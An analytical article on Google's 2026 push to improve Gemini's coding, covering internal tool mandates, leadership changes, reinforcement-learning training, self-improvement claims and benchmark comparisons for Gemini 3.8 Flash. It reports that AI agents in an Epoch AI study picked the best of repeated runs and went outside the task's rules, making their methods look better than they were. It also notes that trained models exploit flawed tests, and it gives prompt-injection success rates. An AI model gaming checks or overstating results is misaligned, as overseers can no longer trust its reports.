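The figure also doesn't measure difficulty. An engineer might spend a day finding a fault and fix it by changing five lines, while an agent writes 95 lines of routine tests in a few minutes. AI would then have written 95% of the new code but done little of the hard part. The figure doesn't show how often engineers had to correct the code before approving it, or how many faults turned up later.

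Above all, the share of Google's code written by AI does not show how Gemini compares with its rivals, which was the subject of the complaint in Bloomberg's report. A company that bars most of its programmers from Claude Code and tells them to use AI can reach a high share with a second-best model. Android Authority's *Skeptical of AI-coded software?* (2026) contrasts Google's earlier figure of about half with a statement by the head of Claude Code that AI writes nearly all of Anthropic's code. This suggests Anthropic relied on AI more heavily, but the two companies may count AI-written code differently.

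### The strike team and Brin's memo

Google was already working to close the gap when Pichai admitted it. In April, The Information reported that DeepMind had formed a "strike team" to improve Gemini's coding, partly because its own researchers thought Anthropic's tools were better. Sebastian Borgeaud, a research engineer who had previously run pretraining for Google's models, led the team. The Decoder's *Google builds elite team to close the coding gap with Anthropic* reports that the team concentrated on long, complex tasks, such as writing software from scratch. Pichai later said Google was behind on these tasks.

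Brin and Koray Kavukcuoglu, then DeepMind's chief technology officer, were directly involved. Brin told staff in a memo that Google had to "urgently bridge the gap in agentic execution" and turn its models into "primary developers" of code. A primary developer does most of the work on a program, while people set the goals and check the results.

Brin also cared about coding because, he told employees, it was a step towards AI that can improve itself (recursive self-improvement). Much of AI research consists of writing code, running experiments and studying the results, so an agent that could do all this well might take over much of the work of building the next model. If Brin is right, a company with a weak coding agent will also fall behind in every other kind of AI. Pichai was more cautious, saying in May that the field had not reached self-improvement in the sense people usually mean.

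Brin no longer holds an executive title, but Cai reports that he used his influence as a co-founder to direct resources towards this goal. Brin also told hundreds of employees at an April meeting that DeepMind had to move faster.

The strike team began as a short-term group. By early July, The Information reported that Google was giving it a formal structure and expanding it to other tasks, such as making presentations. The aim was to change how Google trained its models. The expansion may reflect a larger ambition, but the disappointing data update in late June suggests that the first attempts had not done enough.

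### Training on Google's private code

Part of the plan was to train models on Google's own code for its programmers to use. Ordinary coding models learn mostly from public code, and The Decoder notes that Google's codebase looks very different. A model trained on that code may be able to use Google's in-house libraries without first working out from the files how they function, as an outside model must.

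Google keeps such models inside the company. The Decoder attributes this to the difference between Google's code and public code. A model that used libraries a customer doesn't have would be of little use to that customer. Secrecy is probably a stronger reason. Language models can sometimes reproduce their training data, so an outsider might get a released model to print parts of Google's private software. Google limited the use of Gemini with its code early on because of a similar fear.

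These models can still help the public ones indirectly. If an internal model lets Google's researchers write training software or run experiments faster, the next version of Gemini may arrive sooner or be better, even though it isn't trained on the private code.

### Pressure to use Jetski

Google also pushed its staff to use the tools. The Verge's *Sergey Brin said Google needs to catch up to Anthropic* quotes a memo in which Brin wrote that every Gemini engineer "must be forced to use internal agents" for complex tasks. The Decoder reports that Google tracked Jetski use and ranked teams by it, and that some teams outside DeepMind had to attend AI training. A former employee told Bloomberg that AI use counted in performance reviews.

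Ranking teams by their AI use is sensible in some ways, because people often need practice before a new tool saves them time, and Google needed to see its models fail on real work to improve them. But a ranking also rewards use for its own sake. An engineer whose team ranks low might ask Jetski to rename a variable, a change that takes ten seconds by hand. Such requests would raise Google's figures for weekly users, tokens and AI-written code even if nobody got more done.

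Kavukcuoglu was working to unite the internal coding tools under Antigravity. In April, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that this would happen within weeks. Jetski still appeared under its own name in images that Business Insider obtained in late August, so either the merger was incomplete or Jetski had not yet been renamed.

### Researchers and computing power

From the beginning of 2026, Google put more researchers' time and computing power into reinforcement learning to improve Gemini's coding, according to IT之家's summary of the Journal. Training coding agents this way takes a lot of computing power, because the model attempts each task many times and each attempt can be long.

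Google had to find computing power for this effort. It designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and uses them for research and products, but it also rents them to other companies, including Anthropic. In May, Pichai said that renting out TPUs did not hold back Google's own models as long as the company could make enough chips. By July, Cai reports, he was telling investors that Google would expand its infrastructure to ease a TPU shortage. Google Cloud and DeepMind had disagreed over how to share the chips.

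Axios put Google's expected spending for 2026 at $190 billion. Most of that money could not quickly improve Gemini's coding, because data centers take a long time to build. In the short run, Google could give coding more computing power only by taking it from other uses.

### Kavukcuoglu takes over from Hassabis

On 5 August, Google announced that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, would stop managing the lab day to day. Pichai and Hassabis told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would become DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Kavukcuoglu would run DeepMind as a senior vice president, reporting to Pichai. His responsibilities would include Gemini, frontier research, and the teams behind the Gemini app and developer products.

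Google announced Dean's departure the same day. He was leaving to start a company with Vinyals and two other senior colleagues, Sanjay Ghemawat and Quoc Le. A spokesperson told Axios that the departure was unrelated to Hassabis's move (*Google's AI leadership shuffle*, 2026).

Five of Cai's sources said Kavukcuoglu had already overseen Gemini's development for more than a year, and two said Hassabis had handed most of that work to his deputies soon after the project began in 2023. Kavukcuoglu was therefore in charge when Gemini 3 took the lead and when Google lost it.

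He gained more authority in August. A Google spokesperson told Cai that he would have the final say on major decisions at DeepMind. This could help with the disputes over resources that employees had described, and having the model and developer teams under one person could make it easier to reduce duplicate tools. Kavukcuoglu told employees that he wanted faster execution, according to IT之家. Some DeepMind engineers told Nolan that they feared the lab was losing its independence to Google's headquarters in California, but Google denied that power was moving there.

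The leadership change came too late to explain Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google released the model four weeks later, but Shao reports that this followed months of internal investment in coding and reinforcement learning. Google had also started releasing Flash models more often in late July, while Hassabis was still chief executive. In his new position, Kavukcuoglu could have affected at most the last stage of the work or the decision to release the model.

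Google also hired Barret Zoph as a vice president of research in late August. According to The Next Web's *Barret Zoph is going back to Google*, he spent six years at Google Brain, one of the labs that became Google DeepMind, before moving to OpenAI and then co-founding the startup Thinking Machines Lab. Zoph had led post-training at OpenAI, and IT之家 reports that he would work on post-training and reinforcement learning at Google, though Google had not published a job description. He joined about a week before the release of Gemini 3.8 Flash, when Google's engineers were already testing a preview in Jetski, so any effect of his work would appear in later models.

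## How did Google improve the model in three weeks?

Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash 20 days after Gemini 3.7 Flash. Pretraining a large model usually takes weeks or months, so the company almost certainly further trained one of its existing models. Google's documents support this but omit most details.

### The models behind Gemini 3.8 Flash

The model card (information sheet) for Gemini 3.8 Flash describes the model as "based on" Gemini 3.7 Flash and refers readers to the older model's card for the architecture and training data. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) refers them to Gemini 3.6 Flash in the same way, and its *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) refers them to Gemini 3.5 Flash. The references continue through Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) and *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) to Gemini 3 Pro, the model that put Google ahead in November 2025.

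According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, Google pretrained Gemini 3 Pro on web documents, code, images, audio and video. For post-training, it used instructions with answers, people's preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning data, including data for problem-solving and theorem-proving. Google (2026) lists the same kinds of data in a July summary. Neither document explains how Google trains Gemini to work on software.

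The phrase "based on" cannot always mean the same model with more training, because Google also describes Gemini 3 Flash as based on Gemini 3 Pro, a larger model. SiliconANGLE's *Google launches Gemini 3.7 Flash for coding, AI agent projects* (2026) notes that developers often make a small model by distillation, which means training it on the output of a larger one.

Better evidence comes from what stayed the same. The newest knowledge in Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash dates from March 2026, whereas a new pretraining run would normally bring newer knowledge. The input and output limits did not change either. The gains from 3.6 to 3.7 Flash were also uneven, as these results from the 3.7 card show:

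| Test | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 (changes to existing codebases) | 48.6% | 65.3% |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 17.0% | 30.4% |
| GDP.pdf (expert documents) | 22.0% | 34.0% |
| HLE-Verified (expert questions) | 51.2% | 53.6% |
| LVBench (long videos) | 84.2% | 85.4% |
| CharXiv (charts, without tools) | 85.2% | 84.5% |

The pattern of improvement fits later training aimed at particular skills better than it fits a new pretraining run. A new pretraining run would probably have improved general knowledge and understanding of video and charts, but those results barely changed, while coding and office work improved a lot. GDP.pdf is a partial exception, because it tests how well a model understands documents.

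The cards cannot be complete, though. Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025, so Google cannot have trained it on anything written in March 2026. Google must have added newer data before releasing Gemini 3.6 Flash, but it has not described that data.

Three weeks is the time between the two releases, and the work may have taken much longer. Google's staff were testing a preview of 3.8 Flash by 27 August, two weeks after the release of 3.7 Flash, and Shao reports that 3.8 Flash followed months of investment in coding and reinforcement learning. Google's teams probably worked on several improvements at once and included whatever was ready in each release. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.7 Flash* attributes that model to developer feedback and "algorithmic innovations" that the company planned to use in future models. Some of those innovations may have gone into 3.8 Flash.

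### Reinforcement learning on a software task

Google has not published its method of reinforcement learning for coding, but the general approach is well known. For the online shop that wrongly charges for delivery on a €50 order, it could work like this:

1. A program puts a copy of the shop's code in a sealed-off environment and gives the model the customer's complaint. It holds back a set of tests that check the delivery charge at the checkout and on the basket page.
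2. The model attempts the task eight times, starting from the same code each time. It chooses its tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ. Six correct only the checkout, and two also find the second copy of the rule.
3. The program runs the hidden tests on all eight results. The two complete fixes score 1 and the others score 0.
4. The training program adjusts the numbers inside the model, making the tokens in the two successful attempts more likely and those in the other six less likely.
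5. The process continues with thousands of other tasks, and the adjusted model makes the next attempts.

In one widely used version of step 4, each attempt gets this weight:

*A* = (*r* − *m*) / *s*

Here *r* is the attempt's score, *m* is the group's average score and *s* is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary. With two passes out of eight, *m* is 0.25 and *s* is about 0.43, so each pass gets a weight of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If only one attempt had passed, its weight would have been +2.65, so a rare success on a hard task has a larger effect.

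When all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group. If the model solves a task with probability *p*, the chance of a useful mixture is:

1 − *p*⁸ − (1 − *p*)⁸

This chance is 99% for a task that the model solves half the time, but only 8% for one that it solves 1% or 99% of the time. A company therefore needs tasks of suitable difficulty, and has to keep finding harder ones as the model improves. The tests also need to be sound, because the model will learn any trick that passes them.

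Training gives each attempt a single weight, even if half of its steps were pointless. Over many attempts, however, useful habits appear more often in the ones that pass, so training strengthens them. For example, the agent may learn to write its own tests, which lets it catch mistakes before it submits its work.

Earlier Gemini models had room to improve at writing tests. According to notes on a conference talk published by AI Engineer (2026), GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 wrote them in most of their DeepSWE attempts, while Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so much less often.

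### DeepSWE scores from May to September

DeepSWE v1.1 shows how much Google's Flash models improved on long coding tasks. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the test has 113 tasks in 91 open-source projects. Its makers wrote the tasks from scratch and never added the solutions to the projects, so a model is less likely to have seen the answers in training. A program checks how the finished software behaves and accepts any solution that works.

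| Model | Release | DeepSWE v1.1 score | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May | 37% | |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Late July | 48.6% | About 12 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August | 65.3% | 16.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September | 73.7% | 8.4 |

Gemini 3.7 Flash improved on its predecessor by about twice as much as 3.8 Flash did. A model close to 100% has less room to improve, but 3.7 Flash also reduced failures by a larger percentage. It failed 32% fewer attempts than 3.6 Flash, while 3.8 Flash failed 24% fewer than 3.7 Flash.

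### Why Flash improved before Pro

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 12% on the same test, according to the 3.6 Flash model card, even though it belongs to Google's more capable line. It dates from February, so it lacks the later training that the Flash models received.

People cited by the Wall Street Journal said Flash models need less computing power to modify. Shao reports that this lets several research teams test different approaches at the same time. In an invented example, an experiment on a Pro model takes five times as much computing power as one on a Flash model, and one idea in five works. Google could then test five ideas on Flash with the chips needed for one Pro experiment, which would raise the chance that at least one works from 20% to 67% (1 − 0.8⁵).

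A small model is especially useful in reinforcement learning, which requires a huge number of attempts. It generates them more cheaply and usually faster, so researchers find out sooner whether an idea has worked.

Google also had a commercial reason to focus on Flash. It said that developers' use of its models had grown from 16 billion to about 22 billion tokens a minute in one quarter, while computing power remained short. An improved version of a cheap model like Flash can serve many of those developers with fewer chips than a Pro model would need.

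Google could also have used its discarded Gemini 3.5 Pro candidates to train Flash by distillation. The candidates would only have needed to be better than Flash at some tasks, even if they weren't good enough to sell. No outlet has reported that Google did this.

### More work on each task

Google's explanation for the gains is that "3.8 Flash works harder", taking extra reasoning steps and calling tools repeatedly. This can raise its success rate even if it is no better at writing code. For example, a model that gets 60% of its changes right at the first attempt will finish with 80% right if it runs enough tests to find and repair half of its mistakes.

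The trend began before 3.8 Flash. In May, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Gemini 3.5 Flash used far more input tokens than Gemini 3 Flash, mainly because it took more turns on agent tasks. Google wrote in August that 3.7 Flash "thinks more diligently" than its predecessor.

Later test results from Artificial Analysis give a rough idea of how much of the improvement came from a better model and how much came from extra work. The company's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) and *Google has released Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) give scores on its Intelligence Index, which combines tests of coding and other skills. Both models cost the same per token, so the cost of a task roughly measures how much work the model did.

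| Effort level | Gemini 3.7 Flash score | Cost per task | Gemini 3.8 Flash score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 51 | Not given | 52 | $0.24 |
| Medium | 53 | $0.26 | 57 | $0.41 |
| High | 56 | $0.40 | 59 | $0.58 |

At high effort, 3.8 Flash scores three points higher than 3.7 Flash, but it writes 30% more tokens per task and takes more turns. At medium effort, it costs about the same as 3.7 Flash at high effort and scores one point higher. At low effort, it costs slightly less than 3.7 Flash at medium effort and scores one point lower. The two models therefore perform about equally at similar cost, and most of the three-point gain seems to come from doing more work per task.

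The split could be different for coding alone, and one-point differences between rounded scores mean little. The extra work also has some value. A developer could not have set 3.7 Flash to do this much work, because high was already its top setting. More steps only help if the model uses them well, and many models repeat themselves or undo correct work when they run longer.

The evidence of a better model is clearer when 3.8 Flash is compared with July's 3.6 Flash. At low effort, 3.8 Flash scores 52, the same as 3.6 Flash at high effort, in roughly a third of the time. But 3.7 Flash had already scored 51 at low effort, so most of this improvement came in August.

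### Training in cybersecurity

Google also credits part of the gains in coding and reasoning to "rigorous training in the highly demanding domain of cybersecurity". This is plausible. To find a security flaw, an agent may have to trace a piece of user input through dozens of files to the line that handles it unsafely. It can then write an input that crashes the program, repair the line and check that the same input no longer crashes it. The delivery bug requires similar investigation, and a computer can score the result in both cases.

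Google has not published a comparison with a version trained without the security tasks, so outsiders cannot tell how much the tasks helped. Google DeepMind also found no material increase over 3.7 Flash in the dangerous abilities its safety framework covers, including those in cybersecurity, such as helping an attacker. Although Google trained the model rigorously in cybersecurity, it says that it gave repairing flaws priority over exploiting them. The training may therefore have made the model more persistent in large codebases without making it much more useful to attackers.

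### The self-improvement claim

Google said in its announcement that "long-running agentic loops" sped up development of the two 3.8 models by repeatedly evaluating and refining them. Shunyu Yao, a researcher at Google DeepMind, went further in a post on X that Shao quotes, calling 3.8 Flash "one small step for model, one giant leap for RSI". RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, which Sergey Brin had given as the long-term goal of Google's work on coding.

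In a loop of this kind, an agent might run the current version of Gemini on a set of coding tasks and study the failures. It could then write new training tasks that target the weaknesses it found, start a short training run and test the result. If the score rose, the agent would keep the change and begin again. Google's sentence could describe anything from an agent doing the repetitive work in a process designed entirely by a person to an agent inventing a new training method by itself.

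Google had used similar language twice before, but about other things:

| Date | What the loop did |
|---|---|
| May 2026 | Two agents built and played a game in a "self-improvement loop" |
| August 2026 | Three agents helped to train a robotics model |
| September 2026 | Agents evaluated and refined the Gemini models themselves |

The first two were demonstrations, but the third is a claim about how Google makes its main product. As Shao points out, this is a change in what the company says. Google may have used such loops on earlier models without mentioning them, so the change does not show when the practice began.

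Google has not said how much of the improvement came from the loops, or which model ran in them. If it was 3.7 Flash, one generation helped build the next. If it was a larger unreleased model, the process was closer to a large model training a smaller one than to a model improving itself. Google has also not explained what its researchers did. They may have chosen the goals, written the scoring programs and approved every change.

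The Decoder defines full recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing its own successor without human help. Google's safety tests suggest that Gemini was far from this. The 3.7 Flash model card reports that the model could complete individual coding tasks but could not combine them into a whole research project without human intervention. Google DeepMind found no material increase in this area for 3.8 Flash.

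The timing of the gains does not show whether each model greatly improved the next. If so, the gains should grow or arrive faster. Google did shorten the time between releases, from about nine weeks between 3.5 and 3.6 Flash to about three weeks between later models, but 3.8 Flash brought a smaller gain than 3.7 Flash on both DeepSWE and the Intelligence Index. Two short intervals cannot establish a trend, and a company can also release models more often by dividing the same progress into smaller steps.

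More generally, METR (2026) notes that working out how much AI contributed to a better model also requires estimating how much human researchers and additional computing power contributed. METR adds that companies and researchers tend to report successes, so published examples are a poor guide to the usual result.

### Epoch AI's test of automated research

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether AI agents could, by themselves, invent a post-training method that beat a strong existing one. It gave the task to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, each with 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*).

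Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method developed by human researchers in which a model learns from its previous mistakes. Neither AI model had seen the SDPO paper. On a generous assessment, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. This fell to 15% after accounting for how much its method slowed training and for the improvement that came from going outside the task's rules. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

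Both agents also repeated nearly identical training runs and used the best results, which made their methods look better than they were. If the scores of identical runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points above the average, even though nothing has improved. An automatic loop that refines Gemini could overstate its gains in the same way unless somebody checks its results on new tasks.

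Epoch then tried two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra did best by rebuilding part of the method, but neither model fully solved the task. Carrying out an idea is therefore part of the difficulty, along with coming up with it.

These results count against the boldest reading of Google's claim, that Gemini largely designed its own successor, but less against a modest one. Epoch did not test a Gemini model and set only one research problem. Owen and Bye also accept that agents can already create datasets and improve a score that somebody has defined. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly separates tasks with a checkable result from open-ended research, where agents still lack creativity and judgement. A loop that adjusts Gemini's training to raise its coding scores has a checkable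 result, so it could well have helped Google without amounting to Yao's "giant leap".

The limits Epoch found may not last long. Owen and Bye write that recent models score far better on the task than models from a year earlier would have. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the abilities needed for AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

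## How well does Gemini 3.8 Flash code in tests?

When Gemini 3.8 Flash came out, it scored about the same as Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on two established coding tests. On a newer and harder one, Opus 5 succeeded 2.7 times as often. All of these scores come from the table that Google published with the model, which Tabbit's *Google's official benchmarks and reproduction boundaries* (2026) copies row by row:

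| Test | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 73.7% | 74.0% | 72.7% | 69.6% | 53.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89.4% | 89.1% | 88.8% | 87.4% | 80.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 19.1% | 51.8% | 37.3% | 23.6% | 12.4% |

Google ran some of the tests itself and took other scores from public leaderboards or its rivals, according to Tenten's *Gemini 3.8 Flash Narrows the Agent Gap*, which summarizes Google's methodology. Models compared on the same test may therefore have worked under different conditions.

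### DeepSWE v1.1

The company Datacurve makes DeepSWE, a coding test with 113 tasks in five programming languages. According to Epoch AI, the agent works alone in a sealed-off container without internet access. Datacurve runs the full set four times and reports the share of attempts that pass. It counts running out of time or context window as a failure but leaves out attempts that a technical fault interrupted.

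Datacurve's checks accept any working solution. Older tests often reuse checks that a project's developers wrote for their own fix, and these can reject a correct answer. VentureBeat describes an agent that solved a task by writing the logic directly where the program used it, but failed because the checks required a named piece of code that existed only in the original developer's version.

In June, Datacurve replaced the first version of DeepSWE with v1.1, which removed some unreliable checks. LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1* reports that the new version grades each change in a clean environment. *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) reports that scores stayed close to those of the first version.

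Google ran Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort in mini-SWE-agent, the harness Datacurve uses for every model on its leaderboard. Datacurve's own run of Gemini scored nearly the same, 73.8%, according to LLM Reference's copy of the leaderboard. Opus 5 ran at maximum effort. Sol's 72.7% matches a figure in OpenAI's launch material for GPT-5.6, so Google probably took it from there.

The 0.3-point gap between Gemini's 73.7% and Opus 5's 74.0% is negligible. Four runs of 113 tasks make 452 attempts, so Gemini's score equals 333 passes. No whole number of passes gives exactly 74.0%, because 334 is 73.9% and 335 is 74.1%. Datacurve may have left out a few attempts, but it is more likely that Opus 5's score was rounded. Tenten reports a footnote in which Google says it first gave Opus 5's score as 74% because of rounding, and 9to5Google's *Gemini 3.8 Flash rolling out three weeks after last release*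 (2026) includes a note that the DeepSWE score had changed. A score that rounds to 74% could be as low as 73.5%, so Opus 5 may have finished slightly behind Gemini.

Chance also has a much larger effect than 0.3 points. If every attempt were independent, the standard error of a score would be:

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With *p* = 0.737 and *n* = 452, the standard error is about 2.1 points, so the 95% range is roughly ±4 points around Gemini's score. The leaderboard's own ranges in June were similar: ±4 points for Fable 5 and ±6 for the older GPT-5.5. Shao reports that the ranges for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Opus 5 overlapped. The 95% range for the difference between those two models is about ±6 points. Two equally good models would differ by at least 0.3 points by chance about nine times out of ten.

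The true uncertainty is probably larger, because a model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again. Four attempts at one task therefore provide less information than one attempt at each of four tasks.

Google said in its announcement that 3.8 Flash "outperforms most larger frontier models" on DeepSWE. It has a clear lead of 20 points over Sonnet 5, but its leads of four points over Terra and one point over Sol are small enough to be chance.

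A score can depend more on who runs the test than on which top model is tested. LLM Reference lists a July result from Anthropic in which Opus 5 scored 68.8% at maximum effort, averaged over five runs, and 57.7% at low effort. The maximum-effort score is about five points below Google's figure for the same model on the same test. Chance could explain part of the difference, and a different harness could explain the rest.

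### Terminal-Bench 2.1

Terminal-Bench gives an agent a computer that it can control only by typing commands. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* lists writing and debugging code, setting up software and recovering from failures among the things it tests. Version 2.0 of Terminal-Bench had 89 tasks, each with its own environment, a human-written solution and a set of checks. *Terminal-Bench* (2026), the paper that introduced that version, reported that the best models of the time scored below 65%.

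By September, several models were close to 90% on version 2.1. If that version kept the same number of tasks, each task is worth 1.1 points, and Gemini's 0.3-point lead over Opus 5 is about a quarter of a task. *Gemini 3.8 Flash & 3.8 Flash Cyber Benchmarks Explained* (Zeeb, 2026) calls Gemini's first place here "the single most consequential number in the launch". The lead is too small to support that claim, although matching Opus 5 was still a good result for a Flash model.

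Google has published two sets of scores for its own models on this test, and IntuitionLabs reports a third result, from the testing company Vals AI:

| Published figure | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Google's launch table | 89.4% | 85.8% |
| Google Cloud's developer guide | 90.8% | 81.6% |
| Vals AI's run | 81.3% | Not given |

Tenten reports that Google used Terminus 2, the test's default harness, for the launch figures. Google Cloud doesn't say how it produced the scores in its guide, so it is unclear why they differ from the launch figures. A change that affected both models equally can't explain it, because the guide's score is higher for 3.8 Flash and lower for 3.7 Flash. The newer model's lead is 3.6 points in the launch table and 9.2 in the guide.

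Vals AI's result is eight points below Google's launch figure, according to IntuitionLabs (2026). This is not good evidence that Google inflated its result, because rival models also scored lower in outside runs than in Google's table. Terminal-Bench's team measured GPT-5.6 Terra at 78.4% and Claude Sonnet 5 at 74.6%, compared with Google's figures of 87.4% and 80.4%. The team ran each model in its maker's harness.

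### SWE-Bench Pro and SWE-Atlas

Google published results for two other coding tests in its Google Cloud guide but not in its launch table. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 61.6% on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests varied changes to existing codebases, and 51.9% on SWE-Atlas, another software engineering test. Gemini 3.7 Flash had scored 60.4% and 48.0%. The guide doesn't give the harness, the effort level, or any scores for Opus 5 or Sol.

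Google DeepMind did publish SWE-Bench Pro scores for some rivals in July, on the information sheet for Gemini 3.6 Flash. They make Gemini look weaker than DeepSWE does:

| Model | SWE-Bench Pro | DeepSWE v1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 55.1% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 58.7% | 48.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 60.4% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 61.6% | 73.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 62.7% | 67% |
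| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.2% | 53.8% |
| Grok 4.5 | 64.7% | 54% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 20 points higher than Sonnet 5 on DeepSWE but slightly lower on SWE-Bench Pro. Different harnesses could explain part of this discrepancy. Google used its own harness to test Gemini 3.5 Flash on SWE-Bench Pro, according to Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026), whereas DeepSWE's leaderboard uses the same harness for every model.

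Most of these scores were measured at a model's highest effort level, but Gemini's default is medium. The effort level may make little difference in everyday programming. Tabbit reports that 3.8 Flash scored 69.2% at high effort and 67.0% at medium on CursorBench 3.2, which tests changes across several files.

### Terminal-Bench 4.0

Terminal-Bench 3.0 is a harder version of the test, created because the leading models had similar scores near the top of the earlier one. It has 74 new tasks in seven fields. The tasks cover much more than ordinary programming, and agents may have to produce a database, a mathematical proof, a chip design or a musical score. When the test was released, the best model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which passed 34.4% of the time.

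Version 4.0, released in late August, removed eight tasks and added none, leaving 66. Terminal-Bench reports that two of the eight had become too easy and two had public solutions. Version 4.0 also raised the time limit to eight hours for every task, because some agents had failed only for lack of time or computing power.

Google's table lists Gemini 3.8 Flash at 19.1%, Opus 5 at 51.8% and Sol at 37.3%, without the harness or effort level. The rivals' scores are plausible, since the test's makers had measured Sol at 34.4%, Terra at 20.8% and Sonnet 5 at 14.6% on version 3.0, all within three points of Google's figures for version 4.0.

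All six scores in Google's row, including one for Gemini 3.7 Flash, match a whole number of passes out of 330, which is what five attempts at each of the 66 tasks would produce. If the test was run that way, Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 63 attempts and Opus 5 passed 171. The 33-point gap has a 95% margin of error of about ±7 points if the attempts are independent, and about ±15 points if each model's five attempts at a task always have the same result. In both cases the gap is much too large to be chance, unlike the one on DeepSWE.

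Gemini 3.8 Flash still improved on its predecessor. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 11.2%, or 37 passes out of 330.

### The other tests in Google's launch table

The rest of the table covers office work, science and the understanding of images and video. Gemini 3.8 Flash came first in several rows:

| Test | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 (professional work, Elo rating) | 1545 | 1824 | 1710 |
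| OSWorld-2.0 (operating a computer) | 59.0% | 75.4% | 62.6% |
| Vals Finance Agent v2 | 61.4% | 58.6% | 53.8% |
| Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark | 10.0% | 6.7% | 2.5% |
| GDP.pdf (expert documents) | 35.0% | 37.0% | 40.0% |
| HLE-Verified (expert questions) | 54.9% | 54.4% | 54.5% |
| CharXiv (charts) | 86.2% | 83.7% | 85.8% |
| LVBench (long videos) | 87.8% | 75.4% | 82.1% |
| BioMysteryBench, tasks people can solve | 88.8% | 90.1% | 79.5% |
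| BioMysteryBench, tasks people find difficult | 56.5% | 49.4% | 44.7% |
| LABBench2 (biology research) | 86.2% | 84.2% | 82.1% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash trails most in general professional work and in operating a computer. Under the usual Elo formula, a model 279 points behind Opus 5 would win about 17% of comparisons with it. The legal scores are low for every model because a task counts only if the agent meets every requirement.

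The video result partly reflects how Google ran the test. Tenten reports that Gemini and the OpenAI models received 1,024 frames from each video, while the Claude models received 300 because Anthropic's service limits what it accepts.

Google also published a result on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI reads. Coding agents can be exposed to this because they often read web pages and files written by strangers. In tests by the security company Gray Swan, attacks succeeded 5.5% of the time against Gemini 3.8 Flash, 4.8% against Opus 5 and 27.0% against Sol, according to Zeeb.

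### Rankings and demonstrations

Outside rankings placed Gemini 3.8 Flash lower than the closest results in Google's table would suggest. Tabbit reports that on 3 September it ranked 14th on Arena AI's leaderboard for agents and 18th on the site's web development leaderboard. It ranked seventh for general text.

According to Shao, Gemini 3.8 Flash ranked tenth on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index at launch. Artificial Analysis gave it 59 points at high effort, its top setting, the same score as Sol at its second-highest setting. A rank depends on how many versions of each model a site lists, so tenth place does not mean that nine companies had a better model.

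Google's announcement showed programs the model built in Antigravity, including a 3D game about a wizard in a castle and, from a single prompt, an imitation of Google Maps for the old operating system DOS. These examples show that the model can produce an elaborate working program from a short request, but Google chose them and did not show what Opus 5 or Sol made from the same prompts. The programs were also written from scratch, a type of work Pichai already considered a strength of Gemini in May.

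### Harder tasks and saturated tests

Gemini and Opus 5 had similar scores on two tests and very different scores on a third. The simplest explanation is that good models get nearly everything right on easy tests, so differences between them appear only on harder ones.

A standard model of test results makes it possible to estimate how large this effect should be. Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* fits a version of it to DeepSWE's results. In its basic form, a model with ability *a* passes a task of difficulty *d* with probability:

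1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* − *d*)))

On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the scores of 51.8% and 19.1% imply that Opus 5's ability is about 1.5 units higher than Gemini's. Applying the same advantage to the older tests gives these predictions:

| Test | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Opus 5, predicted | Opus 5, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89.4% | About 97% | 89.1% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 73.7% | About 93% | 74.0% |

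The calculation is rough because it treats every task in a test as equally hard. But it shows that easier tasks should have narrowed Opus 5's lead without removing it, so something else must have held Opus 5 back or helped Gemini.

Faulty tasks could have lowered Opus 5's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1. If about a tenth of the tasks have unclear instructions or unfair checks, even a perfect agent would score only about 90%. Four models from three companies scored between 87.4% and 89.4%, which is consistent with such a ceiling. These faults can survive careful review. In Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026), a reviewer who checked whether agents could solve the hardest tasks in version 3.0 reports that a small number were unsolvable as written, even though they had passed every earlier check.

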